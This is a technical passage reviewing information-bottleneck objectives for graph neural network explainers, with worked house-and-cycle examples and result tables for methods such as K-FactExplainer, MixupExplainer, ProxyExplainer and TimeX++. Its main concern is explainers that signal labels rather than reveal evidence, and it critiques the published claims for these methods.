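Huang and colleagues write that the modified GIB avoids the signalling issues of Theorem 1. It rules out codes that f cannot decode, but the theorem's resampling argument still applies. Resampling preserves the joint distribution of subgraph and label, so the cross-entropy, which depends only on that distribution, does not change, and the compression term cannot rise.

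The resampled motif explainer, which returns the right kind of motif at a random position, carries 1 bit about the graph, and f predicts the label from its output as well as from the true motif. Its total at α = 5 is 1.25 bits, far below the true motif's 4.25. The user would see an intact house motif in the wrong place. The modified objective therefore still needs masking, which keeps G' inside G and excludes this explainer.

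Compression has another weakness. Huang and colleagues note on their conference poster that I(G;G') "allows leakage of low-entropy components into explanation". Edges a and b occur in every graph, so adding both to every motif explanation leaves the compression term at 4 bits. An explainer could add the entire unvarying background, up to the size limit, without increasing this term.

The poster replaces the compression term with a size penalty:

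minimise max(E|G'|, γ) + α CE(Y, f(G')).

The penalty is constant up to an average of γ edges (β in the poster) and then rises by 1 for each further edge. With γ = 6 and α = 5, the motif's total is 6 + 0.25 = 6.25. The single edge and the empty subgraph each total 11, and a whole graph of 20 edges totals at least 20. The motif now has a lower total than the single edge and the empty subgraph at any positive α, because its position no longer adds to the penalty. The house at a random position now has the same total as the true motif instead of a lower one.

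The leak is smaller but still there, since the motifs average 5.5 edges and an explainer could add one irrelevant edge to every cycle without exceeding the allowance. Choosing γ also brings back the problem Miao and colleagues raised, that no single size suits every explanation. Still, this version is much closer to practice, since GNNExplainer and PGExplainer combine cross-entropy with a size penalty and never compute I(G;G').

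### Explaining the label or explaining the model

In the modified GIB, Y is the true label. But when Huang and colleagues train their own explainer, they compare f's prediction on the subgraph with f's prediction on the whole graph. The two targets differ only when f is wrong, which is when a user is most likely to want an explanation.

Suppose f classifies a house as a cycle. A loss that uses the true label favours a subgraph that f classifies as a house, which may help someone studying houses but does not explain the error. A loss that uses f's own output favours a subgraph that f classifies as a cycle. Ying and colleagues had drawn this distinction in a footnote to the GNNExplainer paper. They use the predicted class to explain why the model made its prediction, and the true class to find out how to make the model predict a desired class.

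*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) calls the two aims explaining the phenomenon and explaining the model, and defines a separate score for each. If f predicts a wrong class on the whole graph and a different wrong class on the subgraph, the model score records a change but the phenomenon score does not. The software library PyTorch Geometric uses the same two names for a setting that determines whether an explainer computes its loss against the target or against the model's output.

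For the signal problem, the model's output is a more natural target than the true label, because the purpose of scoring the subgraph with f is to tie the explanation to f. But researchers usually grade explainers by whether they find the motif that determines the true label, and a model can classify every graph correctly without using that motif.

### Which edges a simple model rewards

The effect of keeping the scoring model fixed is easiest to see when that model has one linear layer. For a two-class problem, it adds up a contribution from each neighbour of a node and converts the sum z into a probability σ(z) for the positive class. If the model predicts the positive class, the loss is −log σ(z), which falls as z rises. The best subgraph therefore keeps exactly the edges with positive contributions, as He, Rafiey, Mishne and Wang proved in their paper on edge gradients. An edge that contributes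 nothing cannot lower the loss, even if the explainer's choice of that edge reliably matches the label.

He and colleagues tested this on graphs of 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 were blue and the rest were grey. The model had to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours, and it did so perfectly. GNNExplainer's masks were almost identical to those from a rule that keeps every edge with a positive gradient, meaning that a slightly higher weight on the edge would raise the model's score. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match.

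This result required the size penalty. The cross-entropy gradient for a grey neighbour is close to zero, so cross-entropy under f alone would leave that edge's weight near its starting value, which averages 0.5. The size penalty removes irrelevant edges like this one.

The selection is also one-sided. Suppose a node has five red neighbours, which each add 1 to z, and four blue ones, which each subtract 1. The model gives "red" a probability of σ(1) = 0.73. GNNExplainer keeps only the five red edges, which would raise the probability to σ(5) = 0.99. Each of these edges is real evidence for the prediction, but the user does not see that the blue neighbours offset most of that evidence. Blue neighbours get a weight of zero, the same as grey ones, which have no effect on the prediction.

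This is encoding in the sense of Puli and colleagues, because the explainer chooses which colour to show according to the class. Scoring with the fixed model f restricts the code to edges that f already treats as evidence, but the explainer can still choose among them based on the label.

He and colleagues recovered the missing evidence by running GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as the target, which made it keep the blue edges, and subtracting the second mask from the first. The result had a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients, which distinguish all three kinds of edge. In deeper models, neither the rule nor this remedy is exact, because an edge's effect can depend on which other edges remain.

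### When the empty graph already has a class

The model in this experiment had no bias term, which is a constant that a network adds to its score whatever the input. So on a node with no neighbours, z was 0 and both classes had a probability of 0.5. Most networks have bias terms, which can lead them to assign the empty graph to a class.

A network can distinguish houses from cycles by learning only what a house looks like. Its score for "house" starts below zero and rises above zero if the network detects one. When it predicts "cycle", no edge supports that prediction. Some edges might push the score towards "house" and the rest have no effect, so the explainer's loss is lowest for the empty subgraph.

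*DT+GNN* (2022) gives an example of this with a graph network built from decision trees so that people can read its rules directly. On a dataset where each graph contains a house or a cycle, the network learned to recognise houses and treated cycles as "not houses". The paper notes that if a network predicts a class from its bias terms, it has used nothing in the input, so an explanation should mark nothing as important.

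Suppose the running example uses such a model, so that f now gives "cycle" a probability of 0.966 on an empty graph and classifies houses as well as before. An explainer that returns the house for a house and nothing for a cycle has 2.5 bits of information about the graph and a cross-entropy of 0.05 bits. Its total under the modified GIB is 2.75 bits, below the 4.25 bits for an explainer that always returns the motif. The poster's size penalty does not distinguish between the two, since both average fewer than six edges.

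Edge b also works as a signal again, so half of the original code works when the model being explained does the scoring. A graph consisting only of edge b contains no house, so this model classifies it as a cycle. Returning edge b for every cycle would therefore give the same total as returning nothing, even though edge b also occurs in every house graph.

Whether the empty explanation is a failure depends on what the user wants. It is accurate about f, which predicted "cycle" because it detected no house. But every graph contains the empty subgraph, so all the information about the label comes from the fact that the explainer returned it, and the user can't tell which missing pattern mattered. The smallest explanations that Azzolin and colleagues describe have the same weakness. For example, under the rule "the graph has at least one edge", any single node explains a negative graph.

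If a model does not rely on the cycle, an explainer that highlights the cycle misdescribes the network, even though its answer matches the dataset's design. Benchmarks that use the cycle as the ground truth therefore penalise explainers that correctly identify what the model uses.

### Several motifs and local explainers

Huang and colleagues also use the modified GIB to analyse graphs that can contain several motifs, any one of which is enough for label 1. Each motif is planted independently with its own probability, and the motifs are far apart. The rest of the graph consists of random edges, which are no more likely to form a given motif than that motif is to be planted. The first part of their Theorem 2 states that the best classifier then predicts 1 if it finds at least one motif and 0 otherwise. Label 0 is therefore a default class, and the proof specifies an optimal explainer's output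 only for label 1.

The rest of the theorem concerns local explainers. An explainer is r-local if its decision about each node depends only on the part of the graph within r edges of that node. PGExplainer is local because it scores each edge using the numbers that f computed for the edge's two nodes. If f has ℓ layers, the numbers for a node depend only on the part of the graph within ℓ edges of it.

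Suppose the two possible motifs have six edges each, and the size limit γ is 6. When α is large, an optimal explainer must return a motif for every graph with label 1. Some graphs contain only the first motif, so the explainer must return it there. For a local explainer, the first motif's surroundings are the same when the second motif is also present, so it must return the first motif then too. By the same reasoning, it must also return the second, which makes 12 edges when 6 would be enough. Huang and colleagues conclude that no local explainer is optimal once α is large enough.

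Their proof, which they present as an outline, relies on the local explainer breaking the size limit, but that limit applies to the average number of edges. Returning every motif takes 9.6 edges on average if each motif occurs in 80% of graphs, which is above the limit of 6, but only 3.6 if each occurs in 30%. The compression term can still make the local explainer suboptimal in the 30% case, since returning both motifs reveals more about the graph than returning one. The poster's objective has no compression term and doesn't penalize any average up to 6 edges, so the local explainer ties for best. The poster accordingly claims the result only for some classification problems.

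By the last part of the theorem, a set of local explainers, at most one per motif, becomes optimal when combined with a rule for choosing between them. The proof uses the rule of numbering the motifs and returning the lowest-numbered one in the graph. Applying this rule requires looking at the whole graph.

K-FactExplainer uses k small networks, each of which scores every edge as PGExplainer does. Another network takes the numbers f computed for all the nodes and outputs k weights that add up to 1. The probability of keeping an edge is the weighted average of its k scores. For example, if two networks score an edge 0.9 and 0.1, and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the probability is 0.74. The method then samples a subgraph, runs f on it, and trains all the explainer's networks to lower the cross-entropy between the resulting prediction and f's original one.

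Huang and colleagues choose k without knowing the motifs by first running an existing explainer such as PGExplainer. They count how many neighbourhoods of radius ℓ are needed to cover each explanation, and use the highest count as an upper bound on k.

An explainer that sees the whole graph can also signal more easily. K-FactExplainer can make an edge's score depend on a distant motif, which a local explainer may be unable to do, so it is more important that the reader is fixed.

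### What the experiments compare

Huang and colleagues tested K-FactExplainer on six datasets, using it to explain three-layer networks. Four are node-classification datasets with motifs such as houses, cycles and grids. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random motif edge ranks above a random non-motif edge, so 0.5 is chance. The last column shows the best of the four other methods they tested.

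| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | K-FactExplainer | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.742 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| BA-Community | 0.708 | 0.825 | 0.974 | 0.957 |
| Tree-Circles | 0.540 | 0.760 | 0.779 | 0.905 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.770 | 0.927 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.499 | 0.566 | 0.821 | 0.755 |
| MUTAG | 0.606 | 0.843 | 0.915 | 0.873 |

K-FactExplainer, with k selected by hand, beat GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on every dataset. On Tree-Circles, ranking edges by their gradients did much better than all three.

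None of this tests whether scoring the subgraph with f prevents signalling. PGExplainer and K-FactExplainer both minimise the cross-entropy of f's predictions, so comparing them measures the effect of K-FactExplainer's additional networks. A direct test would train the same explainer twice, once with f scoring the subgraph and once with a classifier trained jointly with the explainer, much as Jethani and colleagues did with REAL-X and BASE-X.

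The largest improvement is also doubtful. When Huang and colleagues varied k from 1 to 60 in a separate experiment, the highest AUC on BA-2motifs was 0.588, compared with 0.821 in the main results. An AUC of 0.588 would be only 0.022 above PGExplainer and below the best other method. The discrepancy on BA-Community is smaller, with a highest AUC of 0.952 in the experiment on k and 0.974 in the main results. On the other four datasets, the two values match.

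Huang and colleagues give a second reason why a larger k helps even when each graph has one motif. Message passing adds or averages the neighbours' numbers, so different neighbourhoods can produce the same result, and they argue that combining several networks partly makes up for this loss. To test this, they widened the model's layers from 20 numbers per node to 80, which should preserve more information. On BA-Community, raising k from 1 to 60 increased the AUC from 0.850 to 0.952 with the narrow model, but only from 0.893 to 0.897 with the wide one. The pattern was the same on Tree-Circles.

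This fits their account, but lost information cannot be the full explanation. The k edge-scoring networks all receive the same numbers from f, and by the data processing inequality they cannot recover information missing from those numbers. Only the weighting network receives any other information. And on BA-Community, the narrow model with k = 60 scored higher than the wide model did at any k, although the wide model should have lost less information.

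The best evidence for Theorem 2 comes from BA-4motifs, a dataset of 1,000 graphs that Huang and colleagues built with two possible motifs for each class. For each explainer, they took as many top-ranked edges as the largest motif has and measured how much of any one motif those edges covered. An explainer that spreads its edges over two motifs scores poorly.

| Explainer | Coverage of the best-covered motif | AUC |
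|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.114 | 0.737 |
| PGExplainer | 0.433 | 0.755 |
| K-FactExplainer, k = 1 | 0.442 | 0.761 |
| K-FactExplainer, k = 2 | 0.615 | 0.772 |
| K-FactExplainer, k = 3 | 0.712 | 0.789 |

With k = 1, the weighting network has only one network to weight, and K-FactExplainer does about as well as PGExplainer. Adding a second and third network raises coverage sharply, which is consistent with the theorem.

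AUC barely reflects the difference. GNNExplainer's AUC is only 0.05 below the best explainer's, though its top edges cover about a ninth of a motif. Himmelhuber and colleagues had warned that when most edges lie outside the motif, an explainer can get a high AUC by ranking nearly all of them low, even if it ranks several above the motif's edges. For one class of nodes in BA-Shapes, they measured an AUC of 0.98 for GNNExplainer, but its six highest-ranked edges included only about half of the house motif.

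## Scoring subgraphs unlike the model's training data

Fixing the model's weights prevents it from learning a label code, but also from learning to classify the small subgraphs that explainers produce. Because it was trained on whole graphs, its output on a handful of edges can be arbitrary. Suppose f classifies every whole graph correctly, but gives "cycle" a probability of 0.1 on the five-node cycle alone and 0.9 on three stray background edges. The cross-entropy is 3.3 bits for the cycle and 0.15 bits for the stray edges, so minimising the loss favours the stray edges.

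Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. *MixupExplainer* measures it by running a trained model on each whole graph and on its true motif alone, then comparing the model's last-layer values. On BA-2motifs, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.58. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the graphs directly, using statistics such as how many neighbours each node has. For the mutagenic molecules, the true motifs were less like the training data than PGExplainer's imperfect explanations were, with distances from the original graphs of 1.03 and 0.81 respectively.

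### Joining the explanation to another graph

MixupExplainer places the explanation in a realistic graph before f scores it. It starts from a more general form of GIB with an extra piece of graph, GΔ:

minimise I(G;G') + α H(Y|G',GΔ), subject to I(GΔ;Y|G') = 0.

Under this condition, GΔ provides no further information about the label once G' is known, so H(Y|G',GΔ) equals H(Y|G') and this objective has the same solutions as GIB, including edge a. As in the modified GIB, the label signal loses its advantage only when the cross-entropy of f's prediction on the combined graph, CE(Y, f(G' + GΔ)), replaces the conditional entropy. *MixupExplainer* makes this replacement without mentioning signalling.

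Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw another graph G_b at random from the dataset.
2. Run the explainer on both graphs to get the masks M and M_b.
3. Combine the explanation of G with what is left of G_b, using the edge weights λM + (A_b − λM_b), where A_b is the adjacency matrix of G_b. With λ = 1, this removes the explanation of G_b completely.
4. Connect the two parts with a few random edges, run f on the result, and adjust the explainer to bring the prediction closer to the label of G.

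In the house-and-cycle example, this raises the loss for label signals. The trivial explainer removes only edge a or edge b from G_b, so the motif of G_b stays in the mixed graph. If f gives that motif's class a probability of 0.966, the average cross-entropy is 2.46 bits, because the class of G_b is random and f is right only half the time. The cross-entropy was 1 bit when f scored the edge alone. The motif explainer removes the motif of G_b, and its cross-entropy stays at 0.05 bits. The loss therefore rewards an explainer for leaving no evidence behind, as does the third network that text-classification researchers added.

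Mixing does not solve the problem of a default class. If f recognises only houses, an explainer can still return the house for a graph with a house and nothing for a graph with a cycle. In the second case, f receives a background without a house, which it correctly classifies as "cycle".

The table shows how mixing changed the similarity to whole graphs and PGExplainer's AUC.

| Dataset | Similarity, motif alone | Similarity, mixed graph | PGExplainer AUC | AUC with mixing |
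|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.574 | 0.940 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| BA-Community | 0.483 | 0.644 | 0.829 | 0.955 |
| Tree-Circles | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.762 | 0.774 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.629 | 0.810 | 0.679 | 0.712 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.579 | 0.901 | 0.679 | 0.920 |
| MUTAG | 0.775 | 0.852 | 0.843 | 0.871 |

The gains from mixing are largest on two datasets where the bare motif was very unlike a whole graph. Mixing hardly helped on Tree-Circles, where the motif was already similar to one. However, the baseline's scores vary between experiments. PGExplainer's AUC on BA-2motifs is 0.679 here, 0.566 in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, and 0.734 in those of Chen and colleagues. This spread is larger than most of the gains in the table.

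The best value of λ on BA-2motifs, 0.1, is also hard to reconcile with the theory. At that value, motif edges from G have weights of at most 0.1 in the mixed graph, while motif edges from G_b keep weights of at least 0.9, so the prediction should mostly reflect the class of G_b. Mixing beat the baseline at every λ from 0.05 to 1, but restoring a realistic background cannot be the whole reason it helps.

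*MixupExplainer* also gives a theorem that the mixed graph is at least as close to the original distribution as the explanation alone. The proof assumes that the explainer has already found the true explanatory part, and that this part is statistically independent of the rest of the graph. BA-2motifs roughly satisfies the second assumption because its designers attached motifs to random graphs. Molecules violate it because the chemical groups in a molecule depend on the atoms around them. A random edge between two molecules may also be a chemically impossible bond.

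### When the prediction is a number

Cross-entropy to a class can't be used when a model predicts a quantity, such as a molecule's solubility. Distribution shift can also do more damage in this case, because any shift in a regression model's output is an error, while a classifier's output can move a little without changing the predicted class.

*RegExplainer* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces I(G';Y) with I(f(G');Y), the mutual information between the model's output on the subgraph and the label. By the data processing inequality, this is a lower bound on the original term. But it doesn't rule out label signals, because mutual information ignores how the output encodes the label. Suppose the true labels are 10 and 20, and f outputs 3.0 on edge a and 3.1 on edge b. These outputs identify the label perfectly, although both are far from the true labels.

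The loss that Zhang and colleagues actually minimise is stricter. For each graph G, they draw two others and call the one more similar to G the positive neighbour, G⁺, and the other the negative neighbour, G⁻. They join the explanation of G to the remainder of each, as in MixupExplainer, and run f on both mixed graphs. Let h be the numbers f computes for G just before its final layers, and h⁺ and h⁻ the same numbers for the two neighbours. With m⁺ and m⁻ for the two mixed graphs, the contrastive loss is

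L_NCE = −log [exp(m⁺·h) / (exp(m⁺·h⁺) + exp(m⁻·h⁻))].

It is lower when the mixed graph resembles G, relative to how much the mixed graphs resemble the neighbours that supplied their backgrounds. The full loss adds a size penalty and the squared difference between f(G) and f's prediction on the positive mixed graph. This squared difference excludes the code with 3.0 and 3.1, because it compares the values themselves. (The printed formula for the full loss subtracts L_NCE, which would push the mixed graph away from G. This is presumably a sign error.)

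Choosing a similar neighbour weakens one of MixupExplainer's safeguards. In MixupExplainer, the other graph is unrelated to G, so its remainder carries no information about G's label. G⁺ is likely to have a label similar to G's, so the condition I(GΔ;Y|G') = 0 no longer holds. An explainer that returned nothing would leave G⁺ intact, and f's prediction on it would often be close to the right value. The effect may be modest, since G⁺ is only the better match of two random graphs.

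Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three synthetic datasets and on Crippen, a dataset of real molecules. The error columns give the root-mean-square change in f's prediction from its prediction on the whole graph.

| Dataset | Error, subgraph alone | Error, mixed graph | PGExplainer AUC | MixupExplainer AUC | RegExplainer AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of motif values | 1427 | 393 | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.758 |
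| Number of motifs | 7.22 | 2.73 | 0.798 | 0.868 | 0.989 |
| Number of triangles | 12.40 | 8.22 | 0.511 | 0.663 | 0.739 |
| Crippen | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.553 |

Mixing reduced the error on all four datasets, and RegExplainer had the highest AUC on each. But on Crippen its AUC was only slightly better than chance, even though mixing removed over 40% of the shift in f's prediction. A more reliable prediction was evidently not enough to find the right edges there.

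### Generating the rest of the graph

ProxyExplainer, the method of Chen and colleagues, drops the assumption that the explanation and its background are independent. A generator builds a new graph, the proxy G̃, around each explanation, and f scores the proxy:

P(Y|G') = E[P(Y|G̃)], with G̃ drawn from Q(G̃|G').

They require the proxies G̃ to follow the distribution of the training graphs and to leave about as much uncertainty about the label Y as the explanation G' does, so that H(Y|G̃) ≈ H(Y|G'). They again avoid using I(G';Y) directly because it is intractable. Read literally, the two conditions conflict, because if every explanation produced proxies from the same overall distribution, the proxies would carry no information about the explanation or its label. The conditions make sense only if the proxies match the training graphs when pooled over all explanations.

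The generator has two branches. One encodes the explanation as a list of numbers for each node and decodes these back into edges. The other does the same for the remainder, G − G', but adds random noise between encoding and decoding. The proxy is the sum of the two outputs. Training minimises L_dist + λL_KL, where

L_dist = −(β/|E|) Σ log p_e − (1/|Ē|) Σ log(1 − p_e).

p_e is the probability of edge e in the proxy. The first sum runs over the edges E of the original graph and the second over the unlinked node pairs Ē, so the loss is lowest when the proxy reproduces the original. The paper prints the loss without the minus signs. L_KL keeps the numbers that describe the remainder close to standard random noise. After several generator updates, the explainer is updated once to lower both the cross-entropy of f's prediction on the proxy and a size penalty like GSAT's.

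| Dataset | PGExplainer AUC | MixupExplainer AUC | ProxyExplainer AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.832 | 0.863 | 0.977 |
| Benzene | 0.793 | 0.611 | 0.845 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.660 | 0.811 | 0.934 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.758 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.734 | 0.906 | 0.935 |
| BA-3motifs | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.960 |

ProxyExplainer ranked edges best on every dataset. On the Benzene molecules, mixing made PGExplainer much worse, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the independence assumption. The proxies were also more realistic than bare explanations. On MUTAG, their distance from the original graphs was 0.32, compared with 1.03 for the true motifs.

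### The same diagnosis for time series

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TIMEX++*, apply the same ideas to models that classify time series, such as recordings of a heartbeat. Two of the researchers, Shirani and Luo, also wrote the paper that proved the theorem on label signals. Their explanation X' is a set of values from a series X, and they minimise

−LC(Y;Y') + α I(X;X').

LC stands for label consistency, the agreement between the label Y and the label Y' that f predicts from the explanation. According to the paper, LC replaces I(X';Y) to avoid the signalling issue.

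In the paper's example of a signal, an explainer receives a long series of random values, each −1 or 1, whose label depends only on the value at time n. It returns the highest value for label 0 and the lowest for label 1. Nearly every long series contains both values, so the choice reveals the label but not the reason for it. Liu and colleagues call this an optimal solution of the information bottleneck, but it is optimal only if the explanation omits the value's time. A mask records the time, so the explanation reveals both the label and an unrelated value of the series. It then carries at least 2 bits about the series, while the value at time n carries 1. The resampling theorem still guarantees an optimal signal, but it doesn't guarantee that this one is optimal.

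The method itself is also called TimeX++. It first fills in the unselected values with random noise b, giving the padded series

X̃ʳ = M ⊙ X + (1 − M) ⊙ b,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Since noise is not realistic either, a generator then produces a new series X̃ from M and X. Three losses guide it: the difference between f(X) and f(X̃), the difference between the distributions of generated and real series, and the squared distance between X̃ and the padded series. A penalty like GSAT's replaces I(X;X'), partly because that term can prefer many simple values to one complex but informative value.

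On an electrocardiogram dataset, TimeX++ scored 0.660 on the area under the precision–recall curve, which rewards ranking the relevant values first, compared with 0.472 for the earlier method TimeX. TimeX handles distribution shift by retraining a copy of f on padded explanations. Liu and colleagues warn that this copy "may be trained to detect the signal", which would bring back the signal problem. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because TimeX++ also fills in missing values differently.

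Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, extend the method to counterfactuals, which are changed inputs that f assigns to a different class. They still mention trivial solutions in the abstract, but in the derivation they justify the label-consistency term by saying that mutual information is hard to compute, citing PGExplainer.

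For a counterfactual, the target in the label-consistency term becomes the new class, and the generator produces a change E that applies only inside the mask:

X̃ = X + M ⊙ E.

On an epilepsy dataset, f assigned 94.6% of these series to the target class, and the masks covered 14% of the values. A rival method, CoMTE, succeeded every time but changed nearly every value. On the electrocardiograms, TimeX++ selected only 8% of the values but changed them a lot, so its mean squared change was 0.77, compared with 0.38 for CoMTE.

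Calling the resulting attributions causally verified, as Zheng and colleagues do, is too strong. The generator can add evidence for the new class to the selected region whether or not that region contained evidence for the old one. For example, if f classifies a graph by its motif, adding a house motif over irrelevant edges could change the prediction even though those edges did not cause the original one.

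### Can the generator decode a label signal?

MixupExplainer trains only the explainer, so no other component can learn to decode a label from the subgraph it returns. ProxyExplainer and TimeX++ also train a generator, which could learn to decode the label for f. If the explainer returns edge a for every house, the generator could learn to turn edge a into a typical house graph. The model f would then confidently predict "house", and an edge that only signals the label would again get a low loss.

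Read literally, ProxyExplainer's conditions even require this. When edge a always comes from a house graph, H(Y|G') is zero, so the proxies must also determine the label. They must also resemble training graphs, and ordinary house graphs meet both conditions. Requiring realistic proxies therefore does not prevent an explainer from signalling the label.

The generator's actual loss in ProxyExplainer contains no label, so learning a code is harder but still possible. The loss rewards reproducing the original graph. If edge a always comes from a graph with a house, adding a house to the proxy can improve the reconstruction. But edge a does not show which of the eight positions the house occupies, so a generator that relied on this edge alone would reconstruct the house poorly.

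A simpler leak is more likely, because the generator also receives the remainder of the graph. When the explanation is edge a, the remainder still contains the entire house. A perfect generator would rebuild the original graph from any explanation, so f would always make its original prediction. The prediction term would then be the same for every explanation, and only the size penalty would differ between them.

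The noise in the second branch counteracts this because it degrades the remainder but not the explanation, so evidence is more likely to be preserved if the explainer puts it in the explanation. Chen and colleagues found that explanations became worse on MUTAG and BA-2motifs without L_KL, which is consistent with this account. How well the safeguard works depends on the amount of noise, which training adjusts.

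TimeX++ is more exposed, since the label-consistency loss trains its generator directly and the generator receives the whole series. It could satisfy both the label and the distribution terms by copying X, without decoding anything. Only the distance to the padded series opposes copying, because it pulls the unselected values towards noise. Zheng and colleagues removed each term in turn and measured the AUPRC:

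| Term removed | FreqShapes (synthetic) | SeqComb-MV (synthetic) | Electrocardiograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.891 | 0.759 | 0.660 |
| Matching the distribution of real series | 0.830 | 0.748 | 0.642 |
| Label consistency | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.621 |
| Distance to the padded series | 0.194 | 0.069 | 0.152 |

Removing the distance to the padded series ruined the explanations on all three datasets, while removing the distribution term made little difference. One would expect this if the generator began copying the input and the mask stopped mattering. It is not direct evidence of a label code, because the generator had easier ways to obtain the label.

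In the electrocardiogram column, removing label consistency lowered the AUPRC only from 0.660 to 0.621, even though the loss no longer included f's prediction. Most of the score on this dataset therefore does not depend on explaining the model. The relevant part of a heartbeat contains its sharpest peak, which may be hard to replace with noise.

None of these ablations includes a deliberately planted label signal. A direct test would fix the explainer so that it returns edge a for houses and edge b for cycles, then train only the generator. Running this test once with the true remainder and once with the remainder of an unrelated graph whose motif has been removed would separate the two leaks. If f predicted the label better than chance in the second case, the generator would have learned which edge stands for which label.

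### Retraining the model on weighted graphs

Soft-mask explainers cause another kind of shift, because they give f fractional edge weights while most models learn from edges that are either present or absent. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, trained a network on BA-2motifs and then varied the weights of the motif and background edges separately. Accuracy stayed high only when both weights were close to 1. In one example, the network misclassified a graph it had previously classified correctly when the motif edges had a weight of 0.9 and the background edges 0.3, which are roughly the weights a good explanation would assign.

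Their method, STORE, adapts the model instead of the graph. It trains an explainer on f, selects a fairly large set of top-ranked edges in each graph, and gives these edges random high weights and the others random lower ones. A copy of f, the surrogate, then trains on both the original and the reweighted graphs. The next explainer uses the surrogate, and the process repeats for up to three rounds with smaller and smaller subgraphs. Chen and colleagues report better explanations on five datasets.

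The surrogate is another model that learns from the explainer's choices. If an early explainer assigns a high weight to edge a in every house graph, the surrogate can learn to associate that weight with houses, and the next explainer can exploit the association. The first explainer trains on f, whose output does not depend on edge a, so such a code would have to arise from that explainer's mistakes. The surrogate also trains on the dataset's labels rather than f's predictions, so it may correct the errors in f that a user wants explained.

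Chen and colleagues prove that f and the surrogate have the same explanation if both are nearly as accurate as possible and the task has a unique, stable explanation. An explanation is stable if it is also the explanation of every other graph that contains it. Since edge a occurs in every graph, a stable explainer that returned it for one house would have to return it for every cycle too. The stability assumption therefore rules out label signals, but the surrogate's training loss does not enforce stability.

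## Objectives that require more than the right label

Stability is a requirement beyond recovering the label, and other methods add such requirements to the training loss. Some compare the model's internal representations of the subgraph and the whole graph, while others check the prediction without the subgraph, favour connected subgraphs, or feed the explanation back to the network. The representation and removal tests usually exclude an irrelevant edge when f is fixed. But if the classifier is trained together with the extractor, a label signal can pass both the removal and feedback tests.

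### Matching the model's internal numbers

Two subgraphs can lead f to the same class for different reasons. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Luo, Zhang and Wang, 2022) gives an example from a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. One positive review says that a film won't win any Academy Awards but will "definitely win some hearts". GNNExplainer returned that phrase in one run and "win academy awards" in another. The second phrase comes from the review's criticism of the film and sounds positive only without its negation.

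Their loss adds a term to the usual cross-entropy:

CE(ŷ, f(G')) + λ L_align.

In the simpler version, L_align is the squared distance between the numbers f computes for each node in G and in G', summed over all nodes and layers. After a readout, it compares averages over the graph instead. The main version first describes each list of numbers by its distances to about 20 reference points, the centres of clusters formed by other graphs in the dataset. If s and s' are these distances for G and G', L_align adds up ‖s − s'‖². This gives more weight to differences that matter within the dataset. For node classification, the main version compares only the node being classified. Both losses rest on the assumption that the numbers inside f encode what its prediction depends on, and a longer version of the paper, *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*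 (2023), keeps this assumption.

In the house-and-cycle example, suppose f computes two numbers before its final layer, one for each motif, where 1 means the motif was detected and 0 means it wasn't. A house graph gives (1, 0), and so does the house alone, but edge a alone gives (0, 0). The squared distance from the full graph's output is 0 for the house and 1 for edge a, so the label signal fails. But if f detects only houses, it computes 0 for both a cycle graph and edge b alone. Edge b then matches the cycle graph perfectly, so the label signal still works for cycle graphs.

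The matching requirement can also be too strict. An early layer may compute numbers that the final layer doesn't use, and L_align penalises an explanation for not reproducing them. f also represents a bare motif differently from a whole graph, as the measurements in *MixupExplainer* showed, so a large λ can favour keeping background edges. In Zhao and Zhang's experiments, raising λ improved the explanations at first and then made them worse.

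They justify the loss with the information that G, G' and the prediction Ŷ share, which they expand as

I(G;G';Ŷ) = I(G';Ŷ) + I(G;G') + H(G'|G,Ŷ) − H(G').

They drop the last two terms because these are closely related to the limit on the explanation's size. But when the explainer computes G' from G, and f computes Ŷ from G, those two terms add up to −I(G;G'). Keeping them cancels the second term and leaves the original objective, I(G';Ŷ), which gives edge a and the motif 1 bit each. Dropping them changes the objective to a sum that gives edge a 2 bits and the motif 5, so it rewards the 3 bits of position that GIB penalises. The whole graph also gets 5 bits, so the method still needs a size penalty.

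The table shows how often motif edges ranked above other edges (AUC) for the version with reference points. In Infection, a node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node, and the path to that node is the correct explanation.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | With matching | PGExplainer | With matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.931 | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.987 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.862 | 0.924 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
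| Infection | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.896 | 0.916 |
| MUTAG | 0.749 | 0.789 | 0.837 | 0.945 |

Matching also made explanations more repeatable. On Tree-Grid, it reduced the average structural Hamming distance between GNNExplainer's top six edges in different runs from 4.39 to 2.21, and PGExplainer's from 1.38 to 0.13. Repeatability is weak evidence for or against signalling, though, since an explainer that returned edge a for every house would be perfectly repeatable.

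A more relevant test used a model with a known bias. Zhao and Zhang attached cycles, houses and grids to three kinds of base graph. They trained one model on data where the base was unrelated to the motif and another on data where the two were correlated. The second model's accuracy was 99.4% on similarly biased graphs but 76.5% on unbiased ones, so it had learned to use the base. PGExplainer's AUC for motif edges was similar for both models, at 0.711 for the first and 0.748 for the second. With matching, the AUC fell from 0.795 for the first model to 0.266 for the second.

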